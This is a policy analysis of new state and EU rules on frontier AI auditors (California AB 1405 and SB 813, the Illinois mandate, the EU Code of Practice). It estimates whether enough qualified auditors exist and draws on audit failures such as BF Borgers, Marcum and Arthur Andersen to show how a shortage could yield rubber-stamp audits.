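On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that govern AI auditors but do not require developers to have audits. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, California is the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 bars anyone in the state from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must supply information such as the services it offers and any certifications it holds. The state will publish some of this information.

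The independence rules are more specific than Illinois's. An auditor may not take on a covered audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not assess its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the matter under audit. A researcher who ran Anthropic's weapons testing and then joined METR would have to wait a year before auditing that testing, but could apparently audit OpenAI's immediately.

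Each report must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If the agency confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

The law treats licensed accountants in good standing with the California Board of Accountancy as already meeting certain independence and reporting requirements, and the Board coordinates enforcement against them. This is reasonable for audit method, since accountants have long-standing rules on conflicts of interest, but good standing does not show that they understand frontier models.

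#### State recognition for some auditors

SB 813 adds a voluntary designation above registration, the independent verification organization (IVO). The Government Operations Agency gives this designation to auditors that have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to assess them, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must submit their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use.

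The agency still has to write the criteria. At a minimum, it must consider whether the applicant has staff with sufficient technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO at market rates if the amount doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. In writing them, it must consider matters such as false statements in audit reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

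To develop all this, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know what an auditor would need to look for, but they work for the companies that IVOs will audit. The shortage of independent expertise therefore affects the drafting of the standard as well as the audits.

BSA, a trade group for software companies, argued before the law passed that the scheme was premature, because California has no general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited. The objection has some force, since the state is defining a qualified auditor before deciding what the audit is for. But Illinois is introducing mandatory audits, and a developer choosing an auditor there in 2028 would benefit from a list of vetted firms. If California had waited for its own audit mandate, that list would not have been available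 for the first Illinois audits.

#### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 gives companies one reason to buy a voluntary audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the state is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it.

Successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that earlier drafts gave developers much more legal protection. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers and an injured patient sued the developer, one early draft would have let the developer defeat the claim by proving that a recognised body had certified the model at the time (an affirmative defence). A later draft would have required the court to assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the patient could show otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). Under the final law, the court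 considers the audit alongside the other evidence.

The final version makes an audit less valuable to the developer, so it probably reduces voluntary demand. It also makes a bad audit less dangerous. Under the affirmative defence, a certificate from a careless auditor could have protected the developer as much as one from a careful auditor. Now the patient's lawyers can ask how the auditor reached its conclusion.

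The provision depends on the standard the audit followed, and its wording doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO. According to a note on Mondaq, the exact meaning of "relevant" is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a company, for example if it found a serious weakness that the company then ignored. Some demand for audits may come from people not involved in lawsuits, such as investors. The note advises them to ask whether a company has had an audit, what the audit found and what the company did about it.

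#### When the California rules begin

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought several deadlines forward. SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, and the order moved that deadline to 1 May 2027.

The date for the register is less certain. CalMatters gives the deadline in AB 1405 as 1 January 2029. The main text of the note on Mondaq says the order moves this deadline to 1 May 2027, but its closing list of deadlines gives 1 December 2027. December looks more likely because the list gives the register and the IVO criteria separate dates, and because the note describes the order as moving deadlines up by about a year, which fits December much better than May. The ban on unregistered auditors starts in 2029 in either case.

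Illinois requires developers to hire auditors from 2028, a year before California requires auditors to register. During 2028 a developer could therefore hire a firm that appears on no state's list. From 2029 the two laws may apply to the same work. An Illinois audit examines whether a developer follows its safety framework. California law also requires a framework, so an auditor doing that work at a San Francisco company would probably be conducting a covered audit under California's AB 1405.

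Under the order, the agency also had until 16 November 2026 to advise, with help from national experts, on whether California should go further. It was to consider placing IVOs on site at frontier labs and having them verify the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. It was also to consider a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. Mandatory verification by IVOs would give California its own audit duty, and placing auditors on site would take far more of their time than an annual visit. The governor can ask for such advice on his own authority, but a binding duty on developers would most likely need another law.

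### The EU's exception for missing evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. A company can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

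Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter promise to have adequately qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators test a model's capabilities and safeguards each time the company assesses that model's risks, rather than once a year.

The Code excuses a company from outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already been through the process. It also excuses a company that looked for adequately qualified evaluators early enough but failed to appoint any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of a sufficient search. A company that relies on this second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must explain to the EU AI Office why no outsider took part.

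The drafters evidently expected that qualified evaluators might be hard to find. Their exception lets a company that finds nobody competent report that honestly instead of hiring somebody incompetent to get a signature. But it is also open to abuse. The company runs the search, sets the terms and judges the candidates, and an organisation the size of METR may be too busy to answer a four-week call. Outsiders could struggle to tell a company that searched hard from one that hoped to find nobody. The AI Office can question the company's explanation, but it has few staff who could judge whether a rejected candidate was good enough.

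The Illinois Act has no such exception. A large developer must hire an auditor every year, even if all the good auditors are busy. A shortage in Europe would tend to result in missing evaluations, which the AI Office can at least count, while a shortage in Illinois would push developers to hire anyone available who can plausibly claim to be competent.

Europe also has larger penalties. Although the Code is voluntary, the AI Act is binding, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $10 billion, that is $300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

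### Virginia, Washington and the companies' promises

Virginia may become the first state to license AI auditors, which would mean checking their competence before letting them practise. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study licensing and recommend legislation, which could reach lawmakers in early 2027. The Coalition is an advocacy group whose experts advised on the Illinois wording and testified on the California bills, so its expectations for Virginia may be optimistic. Licensing would create demand for audits only if another law required companies to use licensed auditors.

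Illinois's emergency management agency can designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's own, but only if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The proposed Great American AI Act, or any other bill in Congress, would have to meet that test before developers could use it to satisfy the Illinois Act. Congress could also override state law directly, whether or not federal law required equivalent audits.

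The Trump administration has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord can't be enforced in court, but it includes Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and Meta, which did not sign the EU Code. If all six companies keep their word, they will be looking for auditors well before the Illinois duty begins.

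Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match it. Within about two months, METR had a team at Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreements with four evaluators. These arrangements give outsiders more time with unreleased models than any US law yet guarantees. But they don't require a signed conclusion on whether stated criteria were met, and the companies chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms.

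The Illinois ban on misleading statements may give these promises a little legal force after the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act doesn't forbid a company from breaking its promise by dropping its evaluators. But if the company tells the public that outsiders are checking its most dangerous models when those outsiders have no access to the models, it is making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could seek the same penalty for that as for a missing audit.

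## Will there be too few qualified auditors?

From 2028, the Illinois act will require each large frontier developer to have an audit every year. There are probably enough qualified people to check whether eight or so companies follow their own safety plans, but probably too few to examine them as deeply as many safety researchers want. By a rough calculation, whether there are enough auditors depends more on the depth of the audits than on the number of companies.

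### A rough estimate

Demand and supply can both be expressed in full-time auditors:

- demand = developers × audits per year × person-months per audit ÷ 12
- supply = qualified people × share free of conflicts of interest × share of their time available for audits

Suppose, for illustration, that eight developers each have one audit a year. If a light audit takes 12 people four months (48 person-months), the eight audits need 32 full-time auditors. If a deep audit takes 30 people six months (180 person-months), they need 120. Now suppose that 300 people are qualified, 40% of them have no conflict of interest, and those people can give half their time. That is the equivalent of 60 full-time auditors, nearly twice as many as the light audits need but only half as many as the deep ones do.

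Eight is a reasonable guess for the number of developers. Six companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House accord. Illinois will start publishing a list of large frontier developers in 2027, which should show the actual number.

Illinois requires at least one audit a year. Brundage and colleagues also want reviews after major releases and serious incidents, with automated monitoring in between. Brundage told Kahn that insurers, investors and businesses that buy AI could start to demand audits too. One good audit might satisfy several of these groups, so each new group wouldn't necessarily add to auditors' work.

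Published figures for the person-months in a frontier audit are hard to find, but cost estimates allow a rough estimate. AVERI's budget comes to about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost would pay for about 26 person-months, and eight such audits would need only 17 full-time auditors. The light audit in the example would cost about $1.8 million and the deep one about $7 million, which is closer to Brundage and colleagues' figure for AAL-3.

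Real projects suggest that 26 person-months may be too low. Apollo Research's work on alignment at OpenAI will take 24 person-months (six people for four months). If dangerous capabilities, security and governance each took as long, a full audit would need 96 person-months. Ordinary security work can also take months. *Improving Visibility Into Third-Party Cybersecurity And Privacy Risk For A State Agency* (2026), written by the accounting firm MGO about its own work, describes a 15-week assessment of one healthcare scheduling company. MGO interviewed more than 20 people and found more subcontractors than it had expected. It doesn't give the size of its team, but a frontier developer would surely be harder to assess.

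The figure of 300 qualified people is less certain. The main outside groups with known headcounts have about 200 people in total, but half of them work for the British government and are unlikely to sell audits to American companies. Accounting and security firms could add many more people, though mostly for the parts of an audit that don't require knowledge of frontier models.

The 40% is a guess. The usable share is larger than the share of people with no industry ties, because a conflict usually concerns only one company. But the Illinois act doesn't define "financial interest", and if the term covers free use of a company's models, METR might not qualify.

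The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others fixed, to change the answer.

| Input | Value used | Light audits run short if it is | Deep audits become possible if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8 | More than 15 | 4 or fewer |
| Qualified people | 300 | Below 160 | 600 or more |
| Share free of conflicts | 40% | Below about 21% | 80% or more |
| Share of time available | 50% | Below about 27% | 100% |

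With 60 full-time auditors available, supply meets demand when each audit takes 90 person-months. The estimates above range from 26 to 180 person-months, so the depth of the audit alone can determine whether there is a comfortable surplus or a serious shortage of auditors. The share of auditors free of conflicts is the second most important factor, because a strict reading of the Illinois rule could push it below 21%.

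These annual averages don't account for timing. If all eight developers scheduled their light audits for the same four months, they would need 96 full-time auditors at once. The example has 120 people without conflicts of interest, but most of them would have to drop their other work. Illinois sets no common date for the audits, so developers could spread them out.

The averages also treat all auditors as interchangeable. Suppose three of the 12 people on a light audit must be able to judge a model's dangerous capabilities or its alignment, and 50 people outside the labs can do so. After the same allowances for conflicts and time, those 50 amount to ten full-time specialists, and demand is eight. If a deep audit needs ten such people, demand rises to 40, and hiring more accountants wouldn't close the gap.

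### Reasons to expect a shortage

James and Chase Malackowski argue in a Chicago Tribune column, republished by The Korea Times, that Illinois has required audits from a profession that doesn't exist. They run AIQA Global, an AI assurance company, so they stand to gain if the state builds the profession they recommend.

They expect the big accounting firms to hire technical people without much trouble, but to find it hard to fit that expertise into an audit method that meets the usual standards. This seems right. A biologist and an accountant on the same team still need an agreed way to decide, for example, how many skipped tests amount to a "material deviation" from the company's framework. Without one, eight teams could produce eight audits that nobody can compare, and counting qualified people wouldn't reveal the problem.

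The Malackowskis are less convincing about specialist evaluators. They say that many evaluators have research relationships with the companies they would examine, and that the Illinois act forbids this. The act forbids a financial interest, so an unpaid research partnership may well be legal.

Governments may also compete with private firms for qualified auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in high-risk American industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They suggest that a public body overseeing advanced AI in the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff for audits, though they call their estimates initial and rough. They propose that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests and leave much of the governance and security work to private firms. That division fits the skills each side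 has, but it doesn't reduce the need for people who can judge models. If the US and the EU each hired a hundred of them, private auditors would have few left to recruit.

Auditors may also need to spend time building new tests. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking" because many models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the results are a poor measure of what they can do. Cisco built its own test for its security models because it had no better way to measure them. An auditor in the same position would have to design a test before judging the model, and might need a different one the next year.

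Brundage and colleagues list expanding the supply of audit providers quickly, without losing quality, among the most urgent challenges. They want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of the number and quality of audits and auditors. A legislature would currently have trouble spotting a shortage in advance. The Illinois list of developers will help measure demand, but there is no matching state list of auditors yet.

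### Reasons to doubt it

Very few companies need these audits, and 32 full-time auditors is a tiny number compared with the staff of a Big Four accounting firm. Brundage told Kahn that existing accounting, assurance and testing firms could move into the business, or start-ups could do the work.

The Illinois audit is also mainly a check of whether a company follows its own framework, and accountants and security testers already have many of the skills for that. If the framework says that a safety committee must approve each release, an accountant can compare the dates of the committee's minutes with the release dates. Much of the work is like this as long as the commitments are clear, and the shortage is mostly of people who can do the rest.

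But a small market also gives firms little reason to prepare for it. Eight audits at $1 million each would bring in $8 million a year, which is tiny for a Big Four firm. Such a firm might decide the revenue doesn't justify a specialist team, particularly if a mistake could damage its reputation with much bigger clients. Demand from insurers and business customers would help, because a firm could spread the cost of its specialists over more work.

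The supply of auditors also depends on where the firms recruit. If Deloitte hires ten people from METR, Deloitte can do more audits but METR can do fewer. Total supply grows only if firms hire from the labs or from outside the field. People from the labs bring conflicts of interest, and people from outside the field need time to learn.

Given these arguments, a severe shortage of auditors seems unlikely for light compliance audits. The arguments are much less reassuring about AI safety specialists, where the illustrative surplus was only two people.

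### Medical devices in Europe

Most medical devices that carry more than a low risk need a certificate from a "notified body" before they can go on sale in the EU. Notified bodies are organisations, usually private companies, that national authorities have approved to check devices. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 set stricter rules for manufacturers and made every notified body apply for approval again.

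The regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. By then the authorities had approved only about 20 notified bodies. Manufacturers had until May 2024 to replace more than 20,000 certificates issued under the old law. By October 2022 they had submitted about 8,100 applications and received just under 2,000 certificates, according to the European Commission's proposal to extend the deadline. The Commission blamed both the notified bodies' lack of capacity and manufacturers' poor preparation.

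In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Manufacturers had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 to qualify for the extension. The number of notified bodies had grown quickly, reaching 36 by early 2023, but there were still too few.

The EU had little choice but to postpone its deadline, because hospitals could have lost devices they relied on when the old certificates expired. A frontier developer in Illinois can keep selling its model without an audit, although it risks a fine. Illinois will therefore face less pressure to postpone its deadline, but developers will also have less reason to meet it.

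### Cybersecurity audits for the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense relies on about 200,000 private companies. It created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to make sure they protect sensitive information. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* reports that about 80,000 contractors need certification at Level 2, the middle of three levels.

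The US Department of Defense began its CMMC programme with self-assessments in November 2025. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026), Phase 2 was to require Level 2 certification for the relevant contracts from 10 November 2026. This generally meant hiring an accredited outside assessor. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* that the department had not identified all the outside factors that could derail the programme. ExecutiveGov names a possible shortage of assessors as a chief concern.

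Companies in the certification business disagreed about whether there was a shortage of assessors. Coalfire Federal said there were fewer than 600 certified assessors and that 2,000 to 3,000 would be needed. In *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck*, KLC Consulting forecast that demand would peak at about 16,000 certifications a year and said it was already taking bookings well into 2027. Both firms have a reason to tell contractors to book early.

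By contrast, ISI estimated in *CMMC Bottleneck* that assessors had capacity for 1,496 assessments in a single month but used only 8% of it. In *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026), Summit 7 counted 1,717 certifications by July, 279 of them in the previous month, and blamed unprepared contractors. Both firms sell help with preparation, so they also stand to gain from their diagnosis.

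ISI's capacity figure looks optimistic. To reach it, each of the 600 assessors would have to finish about two and a half assessments a month, working alone. ISI also concedes that unprepared contractors take up assessors' time with advice and practice assessments, leaving less for real ones. But certifications were running at barely a fifth of the pace needed for the expected peak. Most likely, many assessors had time to spare in early 2026 but would have been overwhelmed later if contractors had all applied close to the deadline. Some suppliers were already complaining of long waits, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*.

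The department suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to start. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) identifies the effect on small businesses as the main reason. The department cited government estimates that certification costs a small business $593,800 with an outside assessment, or about $388,600 if it is eligible to assess itself. If the two groups of businesses are otherwise similar, roughly two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor, so most of the expense seems to come from meeting and documenting the requirements.

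MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the Defense Department told contracting officers in a 3 September memo to remove the requirement for outside assessments. The department had received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half favoured a pause and some reform. In late October its task force set out short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

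The pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports the testimony of Lyndon Lattie, whose five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs. He said the task force had concluded that clearer labels on sensitive information offered the best chance of reducing the number of companies facing these costs. Fewer companies would then need assessors, which would ease any shortage.

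The cost problem that stopped CMMC hardly applies to frontier AI. A five-person company may give up defence work rather than pay $200,000, but even the smallest developer covered by the Illinois act could easily afford a $1 million audit. Unprepared companies could easily be a problem again, however. If a developer hasn't recorded who approved a release or which version of the model its staff tested, the auditor will spend weeks finding out. Better records would reduce the person-months per audit, which is the input that matters most in the estimate.

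CMMC assessors also had an easier task in one respect, because the government gave them a published list of security requirements to check. Frontier AI auditors don't yet have an equivalent, which makes it harder to train many of them quickly, even though far fewer are needed.

### Should a mandate wait for the auditors?

Supporters of an early mandate can argue that firms won't hire specialists until there are customers for their work. The Malackowskis point to the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which they credit with building a profession around the audit of company accounts. But America already had many accountants in 1933, so the laws gave an existing profession more work and stricter rules. Security testers and accountants are in a fairly similar position today, but people who can tell whether a model is hiding something are not.

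Illinois has given prospective auditors nearly 18 months' notice. In that time, an accounting firm can recruit a team, and an evaluation group can learn to sample records and write up an audit file. Training a new alignment researcher may take longer, since even METR's founder spent three years at OpenAI first.

Other examples from the same column could support the case for waiting. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. The Chicago Board of Trade had earlier agreed on grades for grain, so buyers no longer had to inspect every load. The Malackowskis conclude that people first find a way to measure a thing, then a profession forms around the measurement, and then the market trusts it. By that account, Illinois has called for the profession before anyone has settled the measurements. Auditors who train now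 may learn methods that a later standard makes obsolete.

CMMC offers some evidence on whether demand can survive without a legal deadline. After the pause, 78.2% of the contractors in a survey by Redspin, a company that employs CMMC assessors, said they were still working towards certification or already had it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) adds that only 10.6% of subcontractors said their main contractors had paused their own requirements. So large customers can keep requiring certification when the government stops. But most of these companies presumably started because of the government programme, so the survey is weaker evidence that demand would have appeared without a mandate.

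Postponing an audit mandate can discourage firms from preparing for later ones. People who trained as CMMC assessors for November 2026 lost their guaranteed customers four months before that date. European manufacturers that paid for new certificates early saw slower competitors get more time. A firm deciding whether to hire AI specialists for the Illinois mandate will know about such cases, and must also allow for the chance that Congress overrides the state law. A mandate attracts auditors only if they believe it will take effect, so a modest requirement that goes ahead as planned may increase the supply of auditors more than an ambitious one that the government later delays.

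Haste can also weaken the vetting of auditors. The Defense Department's inspector general found that the department had not effectively carried out its procedures for checking that CMMC assessment firms met every eligibility requirement before they were authorised, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). The number of authorised firms can therefore grow faster than the number of competent ones.

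The case for mandating audits before there are enough auditors looks stronger for compliance audits than for deep audits. Compliance audits need few people, most of the skills exist, and firms have little reason to assemble teams until they have clients. For deep audits, Brundage and colleagues themselves think AAL-3 and AAL-4 need more research and trials. A legislature could start with compliance audits and require deeper ones once a public body finds that enough auditors can do them.

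This approach would give developers that dislike scrutiny a reason to keep auditors scarce. Auditors need to learn from the developers' models, so developers could delay the next step by giving outsiders less time with those models. A legislature could limit this by setting a deadline for each step and requiring developers to give trainee auditors access in the meantime.

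## Why might a shortage produce audits that approve everything?

A shortage of a skilled service usually raises its price. If a town has too few plumbers, people pay more and wait longer, but the plumbers still have to mend the pipes because customers can see a leak. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, expect competition for qualified AI auditors to make audits slower and more expensive. They also warn that quality could fall unless governments set clear rules. Quality can fall because an auditor can skip most of the work without outsiders noticing.

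### How a shortage lowers quality

Economists call an audit a credence good, meaning people have to take its quality on trust even after they receive it. If no disaster follows, they learn little about whether the audit was careful, since most years would probably pass without a disaster anyway.

A legal duty to have an audit doesn't create much demand for a good one. Illinois doesn't require auditors to be approved beforehand, so a developer that only wants to comply gains no legal benefit from a six-month audit if a three-week one produces a report with the same headings.

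The developer also has reasons to prefer the easier audit. It takes less of the engineers' time, exposes fewer secrets and is less likely to find a violation that the Attorney General could act on. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told NTIA that AI providers may be reluctant to hire auditors who are truly independent and rigorous.

Careful auditors then lose business to careless ones. The economist George Akerlof described a similar process among used-car dealers in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and so the price buyers will offer, until mostly bad cars are left. The market for audits has an additional problem because a company paying for an audit, unlike a used-car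 buyer, may prefer a bad one, and the people who want a good audit don't choose the auditor.

A shortage makes this worse because a careful audit of a model's dangerous capabilities needs specialists who are already scarce, while an empty audit needs only a template and a signature. If every developer must buy an audit in the same year, new vendors can supply empty ones much faster than anyone can supply careful ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners.

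Many of the new vendors will be sincere. But a firm that underestimates the work an audit involves will tend to quote the lowest price, so competition on price favours such firms.

### When does an empty audit pay?

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a careful audit costs the auditor $3 million, mostly in staff time, and an empty one costs $0.3 million. The developer pays the same fee for either. An auditor who does the empty one keeps an extra $2.7 million but risks a penalty, which here includes fines, damages and lost future business. She breaks even when

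chance of detection = (cost of careful audit − cost of empty audit) ÷ penalty

With a penalty of $10 million, an auditor who cares only about money will do the careful audit only if she thinks the chance of detection is higher than 27% (2.7 ÷ 10).

| Penalty | Break-even chance of detection | Deterred at 5%? | At 10%? | At 25%? | At 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | None: the penalty is too small | No | No | No | No |
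| $3 million | 90% | No | No | No | No |
| $10 million | 27% | No | No | No | Yes |
| $30 million | 9% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $100 million | 2.7% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A $1 million penalty wouldn't deter the auditor even if detection were certain, because the auditor would still be $1.7 million better off. The Illinois act doesn't penalise auditors, so nearly all of the deterrent there has to come from lawsuits and lost business.

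Now suppose that competition for specialists raises the cost of a careful audit to $5 million, while an empty one still costs $0.3 million. The auditor saves $4.7 million by skipping the work, and the break-even chance rises from 27% to 47%. A shortage therefore makes empty audits more tempting by raising the cost of careful ones.

The auditor can also share her savings with the developer by lowering her fee. If she charges $1.5 million, she still makes $1.2 million on an empty audit, while a careful competitor who matched her price would lose at least $1.5 million. If she does ten empty audits before anyone finds out, she has saved $27 million at the original costs and faces a single $10 million penalty. Deterring her would then require either a separate penalty for each bad audit or much earlier detection.

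Many people who test AI models took the job because they worry about the models, and they wouldn't sell a rubber-stamp audit for $2.7 million. But a developer that wants such an audit needs only one willing vendor.

The audit fee probably matters less to frontier developers than to most companies. A saving of $2.7 million is about half a percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the Illinois act covers, and negligible for OpenAI. These developers would gain much more by avoiding a report that delays a profitable release.

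### Opinion shopping

A company can also get a favourable report from an honest auditor by opinion shopping, which means looking for the auditor most likely to give one. For example, a developer that skipped a safety test before a release could ask several auditors whether they would call this a material deviation from its framework, then hire the one who is least concerned.

Suppose each of five honest auditors has a 20% chance of accepting the developer's view. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Readers see only that auditor's report and never learn that the other four would have objected.

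Opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor who will approve it, works best when honest auditors can disagree. They have a lot of room to disagree now because frontier AI has no detailed audit criteria yet. Brundage and colleagues warn that overly flexible standards encourage opinion shopping, while overly rigid ones turn audits into box-ticking. They propose standard contract terms to make opinion shopping harder.

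Evaluators that take no money from developers still need their goodwill to get access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues think this could lead evaluators to soften their conclusions. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the factories stopped choosing and paying them, which supports the broader concern about auditors depending on the companies they audit.

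### Fraud, overload and misplaced trust

A worthless report can come from fraud or honest incompetence. A fraudulent auditor knows she is skipping the work, so a larger penalty or a greater risk of detection may deter her. An incompetent auditor may believe her tests are adequate, in which case she isn't considering the risk of being caught. A large penalty might still discourage her from taking work she suspects is beyond her, but she mainly needs training, or someone to stop her from accepting the contract.

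#### BF Borgers

The US stock market regulator, the SEC (2024), found that the accounting firm BF Borgers committed fraud by copying the working papers from earlier audits, changing the dates and presenting them as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. The law firm Debevoise (2024) adds that one employee entered the electronic approvals of several supposed reviewers within seconds of one another.

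Between January 2021 and June 2023, 369 clients used the firm's work in their public filings, and at least 75% of those filings relied on audits or reviews that did not meet the required standards. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted permanent bans from this work, without admitting or denying the findings.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US listed companies, had noticed problems at BF Borgers years earlier. Its *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) records serious deficiencies in eight of the nine audits that inspectors reviewed in 2019 and in all ten that they reviewed in 2021. Between those inspections, the firm grew from 80 listed clients to 168, while the number of partners leading audits rose only from three to four. One partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year. The two people who did nearly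 all of the firm's internal quality reviews also appeared to lack the knowledge the job required.

These findings did not drive clients away. Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* (2024), by a former PCAOB official, reports that the firm had 173 listed clients by January 2024 and attracted small companies with its low fees. According to Accounting Today, Donald Trump's media company said in spring 2024 that it would keep the firm as its auditor, although inspectors had found deficiencies in every audit they reviewed in their two latest inspections.

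The penalty comes to about $9,300 for each of the roughly 1,500 affected filings. The firm's profit per filing isn't public, so it is hard to say whether the fraud was profitable, but the ban probably cost the owner more than the fine. The PCAOB separately fined a former partner at the firm only $15,000 for her own audit work, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Ex-BF Borgers Partner’s Bad Auditing Judgment Results in $15,000 Fine*.

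#### Marcum

The case of Marcum, a larger US accounting firm, is better evidence than the BF Borgers fraud of what happens when demand for audits suddenly rises, because that fraud did not stem from a general shortage of accountants. In 2020 and 2021, investors rushed to set up SPACs, shell companies that raise money on the stock market to buy a private business. SPACs need auditors like any other listed company, and Marcum took on more than 600 new SPAC clients in a single year.

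The SEC (2023) found that Marcum had violated many auditing standards in 25–50% of the audits it reviewed, and some standards in almost all of them. The findings concern poor supervision, documentation and quality control rather than invented audits. Bloomberg Law reported that one partner oversaw 75 listed clients. Marcum paid the SEC $10 million without admitting or denying the findings. The PCAOB fined Marcum another $3 million and attributed several of the violations to the number of clients the firm had accepted.

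The SEC also said that many of Marcum's weaknesses existed before the boom, so growth wasn't the only cause. Even so, a respectable AI audit firm would probably have similar problems if it accepted four developers as clients with enough specialists for only one.

#### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had plenty of competent staff. It audited the energy company Enron, which hid debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt the next month.

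A committee of Enron's board investigated and concluded in 2002 that Andersen had failed to meet its professional responsibilities. Andersen had also charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on some of Enron's partnerships, so it was checking arrangements it had helped to set up. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents, and it stopped auditing listed companies in August 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but little of the firm remained by then.

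Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm as a whole could afford to lose the client. The Houston partners who dealt with Enron had much more to lose from upsetting it. A future AI audit firm could have the same problem if the person who signs the audit of OpenAI has no other large client.

#### The PIP breast implants

Sometimes the auditee deceives the auditor. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that was not cleared for human use. Its certifier was TÜV Rheinland, one of Europe's notified bodies. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants by the time the scandal broke in 2010, according to DW.

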